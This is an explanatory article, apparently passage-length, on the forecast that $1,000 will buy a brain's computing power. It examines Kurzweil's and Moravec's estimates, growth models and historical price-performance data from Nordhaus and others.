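# Computation per dollar, doubly exponential growth, and the claim that $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain

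## What the claim says and where it came from

The claim is that $1,000 will buy a computer that can do as many calculations per second as a human brain. Its proponents have predicted dates between 2019 and 2030. It is best known from the writings of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who gave dates from about 2019 to 2023. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same forecast before him, with a lower estimate of the brain's computing power and a somewhat later date.

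The claim depends on two quantities. The first is how much computing a dollar buys, and how quickly that amount grows. The second, a neuroscience question, is how much computing a brain does, if it makes sense to put a number on it at all. The forecast date is the year when the growing amount of computing that $1,000 buys matches the fixed amount that a brain does. An error in either quantity moves the date, although errors in both can cancel out.

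The claim concerns only hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time on the website Edge, he said that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

Even so, Kurzweil's forecast of the Singularity depends heavily on his hardware forecast. He uses "the Singularity" to mean technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, and he expects it around 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary of his 2005 book, the research group AI Impacts traced that date to the price of computing. In the early 2030s, by Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computers. Each year's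 new machines would then add at least 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much.

### The units

Kurzweil measures computing speed in calculations per second (cps), but what he counts as a calculation varies. For the calculators and computers of the twentieth century, he plotted instructions per second. For the brain, he counted events at the connections between nerve cells. For machines from 2000 onward, he assumed "neural net connection calculations", which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculations on an ordinary processor of the day. By his own conversion, that assumption alone is equivalent to about six years of progress.

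Engineers more often count floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Moravec used an older unit, the MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A hundred million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. The number of instructions in one floating-point operation, or in one of Kurzweil's calculations, depends on the machine and the program, so comparisons across these units are rough at best.

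Price-performance is speed divided by purchase price, in inflation-adjusted dollars. It excludes running costs such as electricity. Kurzweil's older charts show speed per $1,000, but *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) plots it per 2023 dollar, so comparing them requires adjusting by a factor of a thousand. The doubling time is how long price-performance takes to double.

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another by sending chemical messengers across a tiny gap. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires when its inputs are strong enough. Kurzweil and Moravec both used figures of about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. None of these is a "calculation" in the computer engineer's sense, so every brain figure in cps depends on what the estimator chooses to count.

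The claim also depends on what "matching" a brain means. A functional simulation does what a brain region does without copying its cells, whereas an emulation reproduces the brain's own parts, such as neurons and synapses, and their behaviour. The headline figures are for functional simulation. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) allows 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, or 1,000 per neuron. Moravec granted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives 10^16 calculations per second for functional simulation and about 10^19, a thousand times as many, for simulating the relevant detail in every neuron and connection.

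### Exponential and doubly exponential growth

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so it makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the scale multiplies by the same factor. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and the line bends upward.

Kurzweil found such a bend when he plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century. In his data, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moravec plotted 150 machines, saw a similar upward curve, and described it more cautiously as faster than exponential. Such growth is called superexponential, and doubly exponential growth is one kind of it.

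A made-up example shows the size of the difference. Two series start at 1 and run for ten equal periods. One doubles once in every period. The other also doubles once in the first period, but its number of doublings then rises by 20 per cent each period (1, 1.2, 1.44, and so on).

| After period | Fixed doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 41 |
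| 6 | 64 | 975 |
| 8 | 256 | 93,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 65 million |

Nobody could tell the series apart in real, scattered data after two periods, but after ten they differ by a factor of more than 60,000. A twenty-year extrapolation therefore depends heavily on whether the bend in the historical chart is real and whether it continues.

Doubly exponential growth never reaches infinity, though it is easy to confuse with growth that does. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, and the formula would reach infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity is not one, despite its name. He said explicitly that growth rates in his model stay finite, however abrupt the change may look to the people living through it.

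### How the numbers moved

Moravec came to the question through his work on robots in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He began to wonder how much faster a computer would have to be to match a whole nervous system. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could then do. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing machines were fast enough and that the missing part was theory.

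The price in that first version was a few billion dollars, not $1,000. Moravec imagined wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in an Apollo-scale project lasting about ten years. By the end of the decade he no longer expected an Apollo programme for AI, and thought instead of a supercomputer in about twenty years, given the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him, and he turned to the falling price of ordinary machines.

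In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^13 operations per second, after comparing the retina with computer vision programs. *The Universal Robot*, his 1991 essay, equates this to the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, which were then among the fastest in the world. In the 1988 book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. (In 2004 he misremembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.) In 1998 he raised his estimate again, to 10^14.

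Kurzweil started with a higher estimate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps) and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2019. His later versions of the claim gave different figures, sometimes within a single text.

| Author and year | Brain figure (operations or calculations per second) | Price | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
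| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | about $1,000 | the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 in a list of dates, "around 2020" in the text |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 in the main text, 2023 in the appendix |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | around 2020 |

The German computer weekly Computerwoche printed the 2020 date in its timeline of the 2005 book's forecasts. Kurzweil has given both 2020 and 2023, so quoting him on either date is accurate. The last row comes from his 2008 Scientific American article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, which returns to his earlier estimate of 20 million billion calculations per second for the brain. He had halved that estimate in 2005.

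The brain estimates in the table vary by a factor of 2,000, but the dates vary by only eleven years. This is partly because faster progress in computing offset an increase in one of the brain estimates. Moravec's estimate grew tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his date stayed near 2030 because, he explained, data from the 1990s showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. Kurzweil halved his brain estimate between 2001 and 2005 but kept the 2023 date. With price-performance doubling every year, that change would move the date by no more than a year, which is within the precision of "around 2023".

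Kurzweil concluded from this arithmetic that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate shifts the prediction by only a relatively small number of years. That is correct if the doubling time is short, so his tolerance for error in the brain estimate depends on his confidence in the price curve. The gap between Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 is a factor of 200, or between seven and eight doublings. Those take under eight years at one doubling a year, about fifteen at one every two years, and about twenty-three at one every three years.

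The two men also agree less closely than their dates suggest. Kurzweil required 200 times as much computing for the same money, yet expected it several years sooner. His fitted curve passes Moravec's 10^14 per $1,000 in about 2017, whereas in 2004 Moravec still placed that milestone at about 2030. If Moravec was right about 2030, $1,000 in 2023 would buy less than a two-hundredth of what Kurzweil expected. Kurzweil's allowance for cheap neural-net calculations may account for much of the difference, but it also means that a single observation of what $1,000 buys could support one forecast and refute the other.

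### Why $1,000

Moravec's reason for the yardstick was economic. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and he expected their successors a decade later to exceed it. But these machines cost tens of millions of dollars each. He argued that nobody would use one to produce a single artificial human while people were plentiful and cheap, and that scientists needed the supercomputers for physical simulations that nothing else could do. He concluded that a humanlike machine would make economic sense only once it was cheaper than a person, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for its "brain".

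He had learned from the history of his own field to look at affordable machines instead of the fastest ones. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because researchers had used the gains to give more people cheaper computers. A machine that did roughly 1 MIPS cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s (a Vax), $10,000 a few years later (a workstation), and $1,000 by 1990 (a low-end personal computer). Power per program began to climb only when prices could fall no further, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. On this account, the date that matters for AI is when an ordinary researcher can have the hardware on a desk.

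The $1,000 is a round number that stands for an affordable personal machine. Kurzweil uses it that way too, switching between "$1,000 of computing" and "personal computers". The economic argument doesn't depend on that exact sum. A $10,000 machine would still cost less than a year's wages in a rich country, and if computation per dollar doubles every year, it would reach the computing power of a brain a little over three years before a $1,000 machine.

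The argument also applies to the cost of running a humanlike program, which may differ from the cost of creating one. Moravec expected developers to train such programs "at the factory" on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machine in each robot, and then copy the results into the cheaper machines. A developer who can sell a million copies has good reason to use a very expensive computer once, long before $1,000 buys a brain's worth of calculations.

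## Kurzweil's argument that growth should be doubly exponential

Kurzweil expected the upward bend in the chart of old machines to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As he stated it in 2001, the law applies to any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage produces better methods, which people (or organisms) use to create the next stage. Engineers, for example, design new chips with software that runs on the old ones. Kurzweil argued that this feedback makes progress exponential. He also argued that as the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

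The law also says that any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm and expects a new one to take over when progress under the old one levels off. His equations omit paradigms, however, and describe only the growth of resources and the feedback between computing and knowledge.

### The model step by step

The model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has three variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

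V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Writing dW/dt for the rate at which W changes:

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount and e, the base of natural logarithms, is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, and V also grows exponentially because it is proportional to W.

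To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

N times V is the total amount of computation in the world. He now makes the growth of knowledge proportional to that total:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and a constant times N on the right. The growth rate therefore rises exactly as fast as the resources do. Adding up all the growth since time zero gives the solution, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

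ln W = ln W₀ + (c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)

The logarithm of W contains an exponential, so W is doubly exponential, and V with it.

Nobody can measure W, but since V is proportional to W, knowledge drops out of the model altogether. With k for the combined constants, what remains is:

(dV/dt)/V = kN

The testable part of Kurzweil's model is its claim that the growth rate of computation per dollar is proportional to the resources going into computation. If spending doubles, computation per dollar should grow at twice the rate. If spending levels off, growth should become an ordinary exponential, with a constant rate.

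### Why the curve stops short of infinity

Kurzweil has another route to the same result, which needs no growth in resources. He compares knowledge to a network such as the internet. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to each user rises but doesn't double. He takes the value per user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. Adding a term of that form to the growth of knowledge gives:

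dW/dt = W + W ln W

If u stands for ln W, this becomes du/dt = 1 + u. So u grows exponentially, and W grows doubly exponentially. (Kurzweil's own solution, W = e^(e^t), strictly belongs to dW/dt = W ln W, without the first W. The slip doesn't affect the type of growth.)

Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed that a network's value grows as n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement. The difference matters a great deal when the rule is applied to knowledge, W. If dW/dt = W² and W starts at 1, then W = 1/(1 − t). W reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and W becomes infinite at t = 1. Any power a above 1 leads to the same kind of finite-time singularity, because the solution of dW/dt = W^a is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a−1)), which becomes infinite at time T.

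*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on whether AI research could speed itself up, gives a general test for such blow-ups in any equation of the form dW/dt = f(W). The time W takes to grow by a small step is the size of the step divided by f(W). Adding up these times gives the time to reach infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(W). If the integral is finite, W becomes infinite on a definite date. This happens when f(W) = W². When f(W) = W ln W, the integral is ln(ln W), which increases very slowly but without limit, so W never becomes infinite.

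| Rate of growth, dW/dt | Kind of growth |
|---|---|
| W | exponential |
| W ln W | doubly exponential, always finite |
| W × ln W × ln(ln W) | triply exponential, always finite |
| W × (ln W)^1.1 | infinite on a definite date |
| W^1.1 | infinite on a definite date |

Doubly exponential growth therefore falls in a narrow range between plain exponential growth and a singularity. Ord warns against concluding that it must be improbable, because the range looks vanishingly narrow only if we already assume that growth follows some power of W. Kurzweil still needs a reason to expect growth to fall within that range.

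Moravec (1999) had reached a different result in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, this gives a regular Moore's law. Once computers do the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V, and computing power becomes infinite on a definite date. Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but nearly all the weaker versions he tried also produced a singularity. V = W² still did, and only V = W, which is Kurzweil's assumption, gave an exponential instead. He found the cases between V = W² and V = W hard to analyse, and Kurzweil's W ln W is one of them.

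Kurzweil rejects a singular equation because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. The argument from finite resources is weak, because a doubly exponential curve also passes every finite limit, though later. Ord doubts that anyone who works with singular equations expects a real quantity to reach infinity. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential does when growth levels off.

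Ord's paper contains a better argument for Kurzweil's choice, based on the generation time, which is the time taken to go once around the feedback loop. A quantity can become infinite on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Designing a chip and building the factory for it takes time, and if that time has any lower limit above zero, such a singularity is impossible. Doubly exponential growth is still possible if each generation multiplies performance by more than the last one did.

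Kurzweil's forecast does not require an infinity either. He explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that the metaphor behind his "Singularity" is the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see.

### An error in the 2001 formula

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil derived the model less carefully. He ended with this general formula, in which every C is a constant, and called it a double exponential:

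V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Kurzweil's formula simplifies to V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), because raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, just as (2^3)^4 is 2^12. The logarithm of V therefore grows with the square of time, and the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. This is not doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.

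In *Discovering a Regularity*, a study of eight centuries of small arms, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) compared several growth curves. They treat the "quadratic exponential", whose growth rate rises linearly, and the double exponential as different models. They credit the double exponential to Kurzweil's 2001 essay, evidently following his verbal description rather than his formula.

The mistake is probably in the notation. A double exponential needs the second power inside the exponent, as in Cb^(Cc^t), and the solution in the 2005 appendix has it there. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his data in 2001 is also a true double exponential, so his dates don't depend on the faulty formula.

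The difference would have mattered more for his later milestones than for the $1,000 brain. A quadratic exponential that passes through the fitted curve's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 reaches 10^16 cps per $1,000 in 2026, three years after Kurzweil's date. It reaches 10^26, his figure for all human brains combined, in about 2059, ten years after his date.

### The fitted curve and its values

Kurzweil matched the following formula to his twentieth-century machines, and it appears in both the essay and the appendix:

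cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. In 1900 the formula raises 3.4 to the power zero, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5. At that rate, $1,000 worth of machinery does one calculation every 28 hours. A century later the 6 has become 20.4, and the exponent of 10 is 9.4. The table gives further values, calculated from the formula and not measured on real machines. Each row's doubling time is log 2 (about 0.301) divided by the yearly rise in the exponent of 10 at that date.

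| Year | Exponent of 10 | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6.00 − 11 = −5.00 | 10^−5 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 11.06 − 11 = 0.06 | about 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 20.40 − 11 = 9.40 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 27.03 − 11 = 16.03 | 10^16 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 27.70 − 11 = 16.70 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.9 |

The curve agrees fairly well with Kurzweil's verbal summary of his data. Its average doubling time is 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, where he gave three, and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, where he gave two. But the curve doesn't reach the one-year doubling time he reported in 2001 until about 2015.

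The date for the $1,000 brain depends little on whether the acceleration continued after 2000. If the doubling time had stayed fixed at the formula's value for 2000, about 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in 2026 instead of 2023. With a fixed doubling time of two years from the same starting point, the date would be about 2044. The date therefore depends mainly on whether price-performance was doubling about every 1.2 years around 2000 and whether it kept up that pace. Continued acceleration matters more for the distant milestones. Without it, the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains moves from 2049 to about 2066.

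### Did growing resources speed up progress?

The fitted curve has the same mathematical form as the model, so it shows how fast N must have grown if the model is right. The curve's growth rate itself increases by about 1.2 per cent a year, or a factor of 3.4 in a century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to N, so the resources devoted to computation should also have grown by a factor of only 3.4 between 1900 and 2000.

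In 2005, Kurzweil put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year. If it had grown by 1.2 per cent a year, as the model implies, it would have been nearly $300 billion in 1900, when the machines on his chart were electromechanical tabulators for the US census. Real spending must therefore have grown many times more than the model allows. If the growth rate of computation per dollar had risen in proportion to spending, the curve would bend upward far more sharply than the one Kurzweil found. More money may well have sped up progress, but much less than proportionally.

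In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and two other economists compared the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. This number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a growth rate of around 35 per cent a year.

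Each unit of research effort came to produce about an eighteenth as much growth. The fall was by a factor of 8 under the most conservative measure of spending on chip research, and 26 under a broader one. If the growth rate were proportional to research effort, it too would have risen 18-fold, and the doubling time would have fallen from two years to about six weeks. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported the 18-fold increase again in the published version in the *American Economic Review*.

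The economists describe the pattern with an equation that resembles Kurzweil's. If A is the level of technology and S the research effort, then:

(dA/dt)/A = αS × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as technology advances. Growth stays steady only if S rises fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), so the growth rate of A must equal the growth rate of S divided by β. For Moore's law, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor numbers grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Research productivity therefore halves each time the number of transistors rises 32-fold, which happened about every ten years. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases for which Bloom and colleagues report them.

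Kurzweil's model is the special case in which β is zero. Putting β into his equation gives:

(dV/dt)/V = kN × V^(−β)

If N grows exponentially, as he assumes, and starts from N₀, this has an exact solution:

V^β = V₀^β + (βkN₀/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)

As time passes, the exponential term dominates and V grows like e^(c₄t/β), an ordinary exponential with a constant growth rate of c₄/β. This happens for any β above zero, however small. A negative β, meaning that progress gets easier as it goes on, would produce a finite-time singularity. Within this family of equations, only a β of exactly zero gives Kurzweil's doubly exponential growth.

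In this solution, growth that starts below its eventual rate of c₄/β speeds up for a time and then settles at that rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend upward, perhaps for decades, before becoming straight. An upward bend in the twentieth-century record, if statistical tests confirm one, is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find, and is not enough reason to expect the bend to continue.

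The comparison between the two models is imperfect. Kurzweil's N covers all resources for computation, while Bloom and colleagues count only research spending on chips. The number of transistors on a chip also differs from computation per dollar, since smaller transistors run faster. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that failing to count some early research spending would exaggerate the rise in effort, and they tried to reduce this problem by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. They assumed steady growth to calculate their β of 0.2, so it doesn't independently confirm that growth was steady.

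Even accounting for these differences, the proportional relationship is unlikely to hold. Kurzweil's own fitted curve for computation per dollar does accelerate, but its growth rate rose by a factor of only 1.7 between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity still fell roughly tenfold.

### Multiplying innovations and new paradigms

Kurzweil's writings suggest two replies. One is that innovations multiply each other's effects. His examples are CMOS (a type of low-power circuit), pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) and the fast Fourier transform (a quicker method for a common calculation in signal processing). Each improves computing power by its own factor, independently of the others. He therefore calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative.

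This reply doesn't answer Bloom and colleagues, who already define an idea as a proportional improvement. By their definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth, yet they find that the same growth takes 18 times the effort. The reply would also lead to Moravec's singularity, if every increment of knowledge multiplies computing power and computing power drives the growth of knowledge. Kurzweil works through an equation of this kind himself (dW/dt = C^W, with C above 1) and rejects it because it becomes infinite. He needs innovations to reinforce one another just enough to make dW/dt proportional to W ln W. Apart from the analogy with networks, his only reason for choosing that amount is that it fits the data.

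Something similar happens if computers take over the research. Kurzweil's model gives them a role from the start, since better computers help engineers design their successors sooner. Ord models the case where AI does all the research, so that research labour equals the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software. If the amount of hardware is fixed, the growth of efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Here λ is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. Whenever λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and the equation has a finite-time singularity. A β as low as the 0.2 for chips would easily allow this. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth once machines replace human researchers. But it does count against Kurzweil's explanation of the growth up to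 his 2023 date, because that growth came from an industry that kept hiring more people.

Kurzweil's other reply is stronger. He argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then fast, then levels off. In a response to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he argued that the pressure to find a new paradigm increases as the limits of the current one become apparent. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum, transistors replaced them. The data on chip research from 1971 to 2014 come entirely from the integrated-circuit paradigm. Kurzweil would expect costs to rise late in the life of a paradigm, and three-dimensional circuits, his candidate for the next one, might lower them again.

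Bloom and colleagues consider a version of this objection for the economy as a whole, which is that research may get harder within every product line while people keep inventing new lines. They find no sign in the aggregate figures that new lines offset the growing difficulty. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. They concede that inventing new products may be as easy as ever if all the additional research has gone into improving existing ones, but they think this is unlikely. Their figures cover the whole economy and can't show whether a new computing paradigm would restore research productivity in computing.

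A succession of paradigms would also explain only why growth continues. For growth to accelerate, each new paradigm must arrive sooner or bring faster growth than the last. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil claimed that the time between paradigm shifts, across technology in general, was halving every decade, but his own dates for computing don't show this trend. By his count, four paradigms (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors) spanned the period from the 1890 census to about 1958, an average of 17 years each. He expected the next, the integrated circuit, to last until as late as 2019, about 60 years.

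## The twentieth-century record and tests of its shape

Computation became enormously cheaper during the twentieth century. Kurzweil's forecast depends on whether the doubling time of computation per dollar kept shrinking, as his model requires, or changed once or twice and otherwise stayed the same. To find out, researchers have to compare machines as different as a desk calculator, a relay computer and a microprocessor, and their method of comparison affects the answer.

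### One scale for clerks and microprocessors

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), collects data on 253 devices and assigns a speed of 1 to a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

Nordhaus relied on addition time for machines from before about 1944, because almost no commercial machine did anything but add. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed its operator would add repeatedly. For later machines he used instructions per second, formulas that combine speed with memory, and eventually benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs.

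One of the formulas is Moravec's. It estimates how much information a machine delivers per second:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The word length is the size of the numbers the machine handles. Moravec assumed seven additions for every multiplication, so a clerk who takes 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply averages (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds per operation. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assigns manual calculation 3.3 bits of memory, or one decimal digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16, and dividing by 16 seconds gives the clerk a score of 1. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that engineers treat as a 1-MIPS machine, scores about 150 million on Nordhaus's scale, so one instruction per second corresponds to roughly 150 of his units.

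An index that links addition times to modern benchmarks could drift over such a range. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Moravec's formula put the machine at 4.7 × 10^11 times manual speed, close to the linked index's 4.1 × 10^11. But the check covers only simple arithmetic. When Nordhaus compared two sets of office benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, one showed performance per dollar improving by 24 per cent a year and the other by 38 per cent, a difference he couldn't explain.

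The data are much weaker before 1945. Estimates of the same early machine's performance differ by as much as a factor of three. Nordhaus found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. The electrical tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 US census illustrates the difficulty. In an 1889 test it processed about one card every two seconds, far faster than any other method, but it could only count, so its rating in computations per second depends on an analyst's assumptions about how it would have done arithmetic.

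Nordhaus also recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

### What counts as the price

Kurzweil plotted speed per $1,000 of purchase price. Nordhaus estimated the full cost of using a machine, including labour. He assumed 10 per cent interest, 10 per cent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 machine costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs.

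This difference matters most for the early machines. In 1909 Burroughs advertised that its calculator let an "eight dollar a week clerk" add a column of figures in a sixth of the time. That clerk earned about $400 a year, which was more than the yearly cost of his machine unless its price exceeded about $2,000. A cheaper calculator would therefore look like considerable progress on a chart of machine prices, but it would only slightly reduce the cost of a calculation once the clerk's wages were included. This may partly explain why Nordhaus found much slower progress before the Second World War than Kurzweil did.

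The adjustment for inflation matters less. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion relative to prices in general and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. That tenfold difference amounts to only about 1.5 percentage points a year over the 156 years.

A computer's price covers more than computing power. In late 2005, a Dell desktop computer cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for drives, ports, assembly, software and so on. Economists often estimate a computer's value from its features instead of timing it on a task, and by their measures prices fell more slowly. The US government's index for personal computers fell by 28.6 per cent a year between 1990 and 2004, relative to prices in general. Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by 57.5 per cent a year between 1990 and 2002. His figure is a logarithmic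 rate, so computing power per dollar doubled every 1.2 years (0.693 divided by 0.575). Kurzweil's fitted formula gives the same doubling time for 2000.

### Typical machines and record-setters

Kurzweil described his 49 machines as "famous calculators and computers", a criterion that favours landmarks over ordinary models. His sources for the 2005 version of the chart, listed in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include online chronologies, computer magazines, histories of computing and Moravec's list of processors. Kurzweil's chart and Moravec's are therefore not independent evidence for the upward bend.

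Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought some calculator from 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. No such calculator exists, but this shows only that price-performance rose, not whether the line on the chart was straight or curved.

Nordhaus included ordinary machines and calculated medians and trends across all of them. The other approach is to keep only machines that beat everything before them. *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, by Koh and Magee (2006), is the main source of such data. This method suits incomplete archives, because a researcher needs to find only the best machines.

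If only record-setting machines are counted, one exaggerated entry can hide every real record that follows until some machine exceeds the false figure. (Magee later confirmed that the data for one computer from 2001 were wrong.) Archives also hold many more machines from recent decades than from the 1900s, and the best of a hundred machines will usually be further above the average than the best of five. This could make progress appear to speed up slightly when it hadn't.

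These choices lead to very different accounts of the years before electronics. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time between 1910 and 1950 implies a 10,000-fold improvement. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the record into three growth curves. On the earliest, from 1890 to 1960, performance per dollar doubled only every seven years, or about 50-fold growth in forty years. Nordhaus's median cost of computing power fell by a factor of less than four between 1900–1939 and the 1940s.

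The accounts agree more closely for the period after the war. Gray's next curve, from 1955 to 1985, doubled every 2.3 years. Nordhaus's cost figures imply a doubling time of 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980, and 1.1 years after 1980. He put the improvement over the whole period since 1945 at 45 per cent a year. His earlier working paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), gave 55 per cent a year for 1940 to 2001. The two figures probably describe much the same growth, since a logarithmic rate of 45 per cent is an ordinary rate of 57 per cent.

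### Testing the plain exponential

The most thorough statistical test is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses six series of record-setters from Koh and Magee, which cover information storage, transmission and computing speed, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The two computing series run from mechanical calculators to modern personal computers and supercomputers, one in MIPS and the other in MIPS per 2004 dollar.

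Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. That method assumes a constant growth rate. It also assumes independent errors, so that if one machine is above the trend line, the next is no more likely to be above it. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held.

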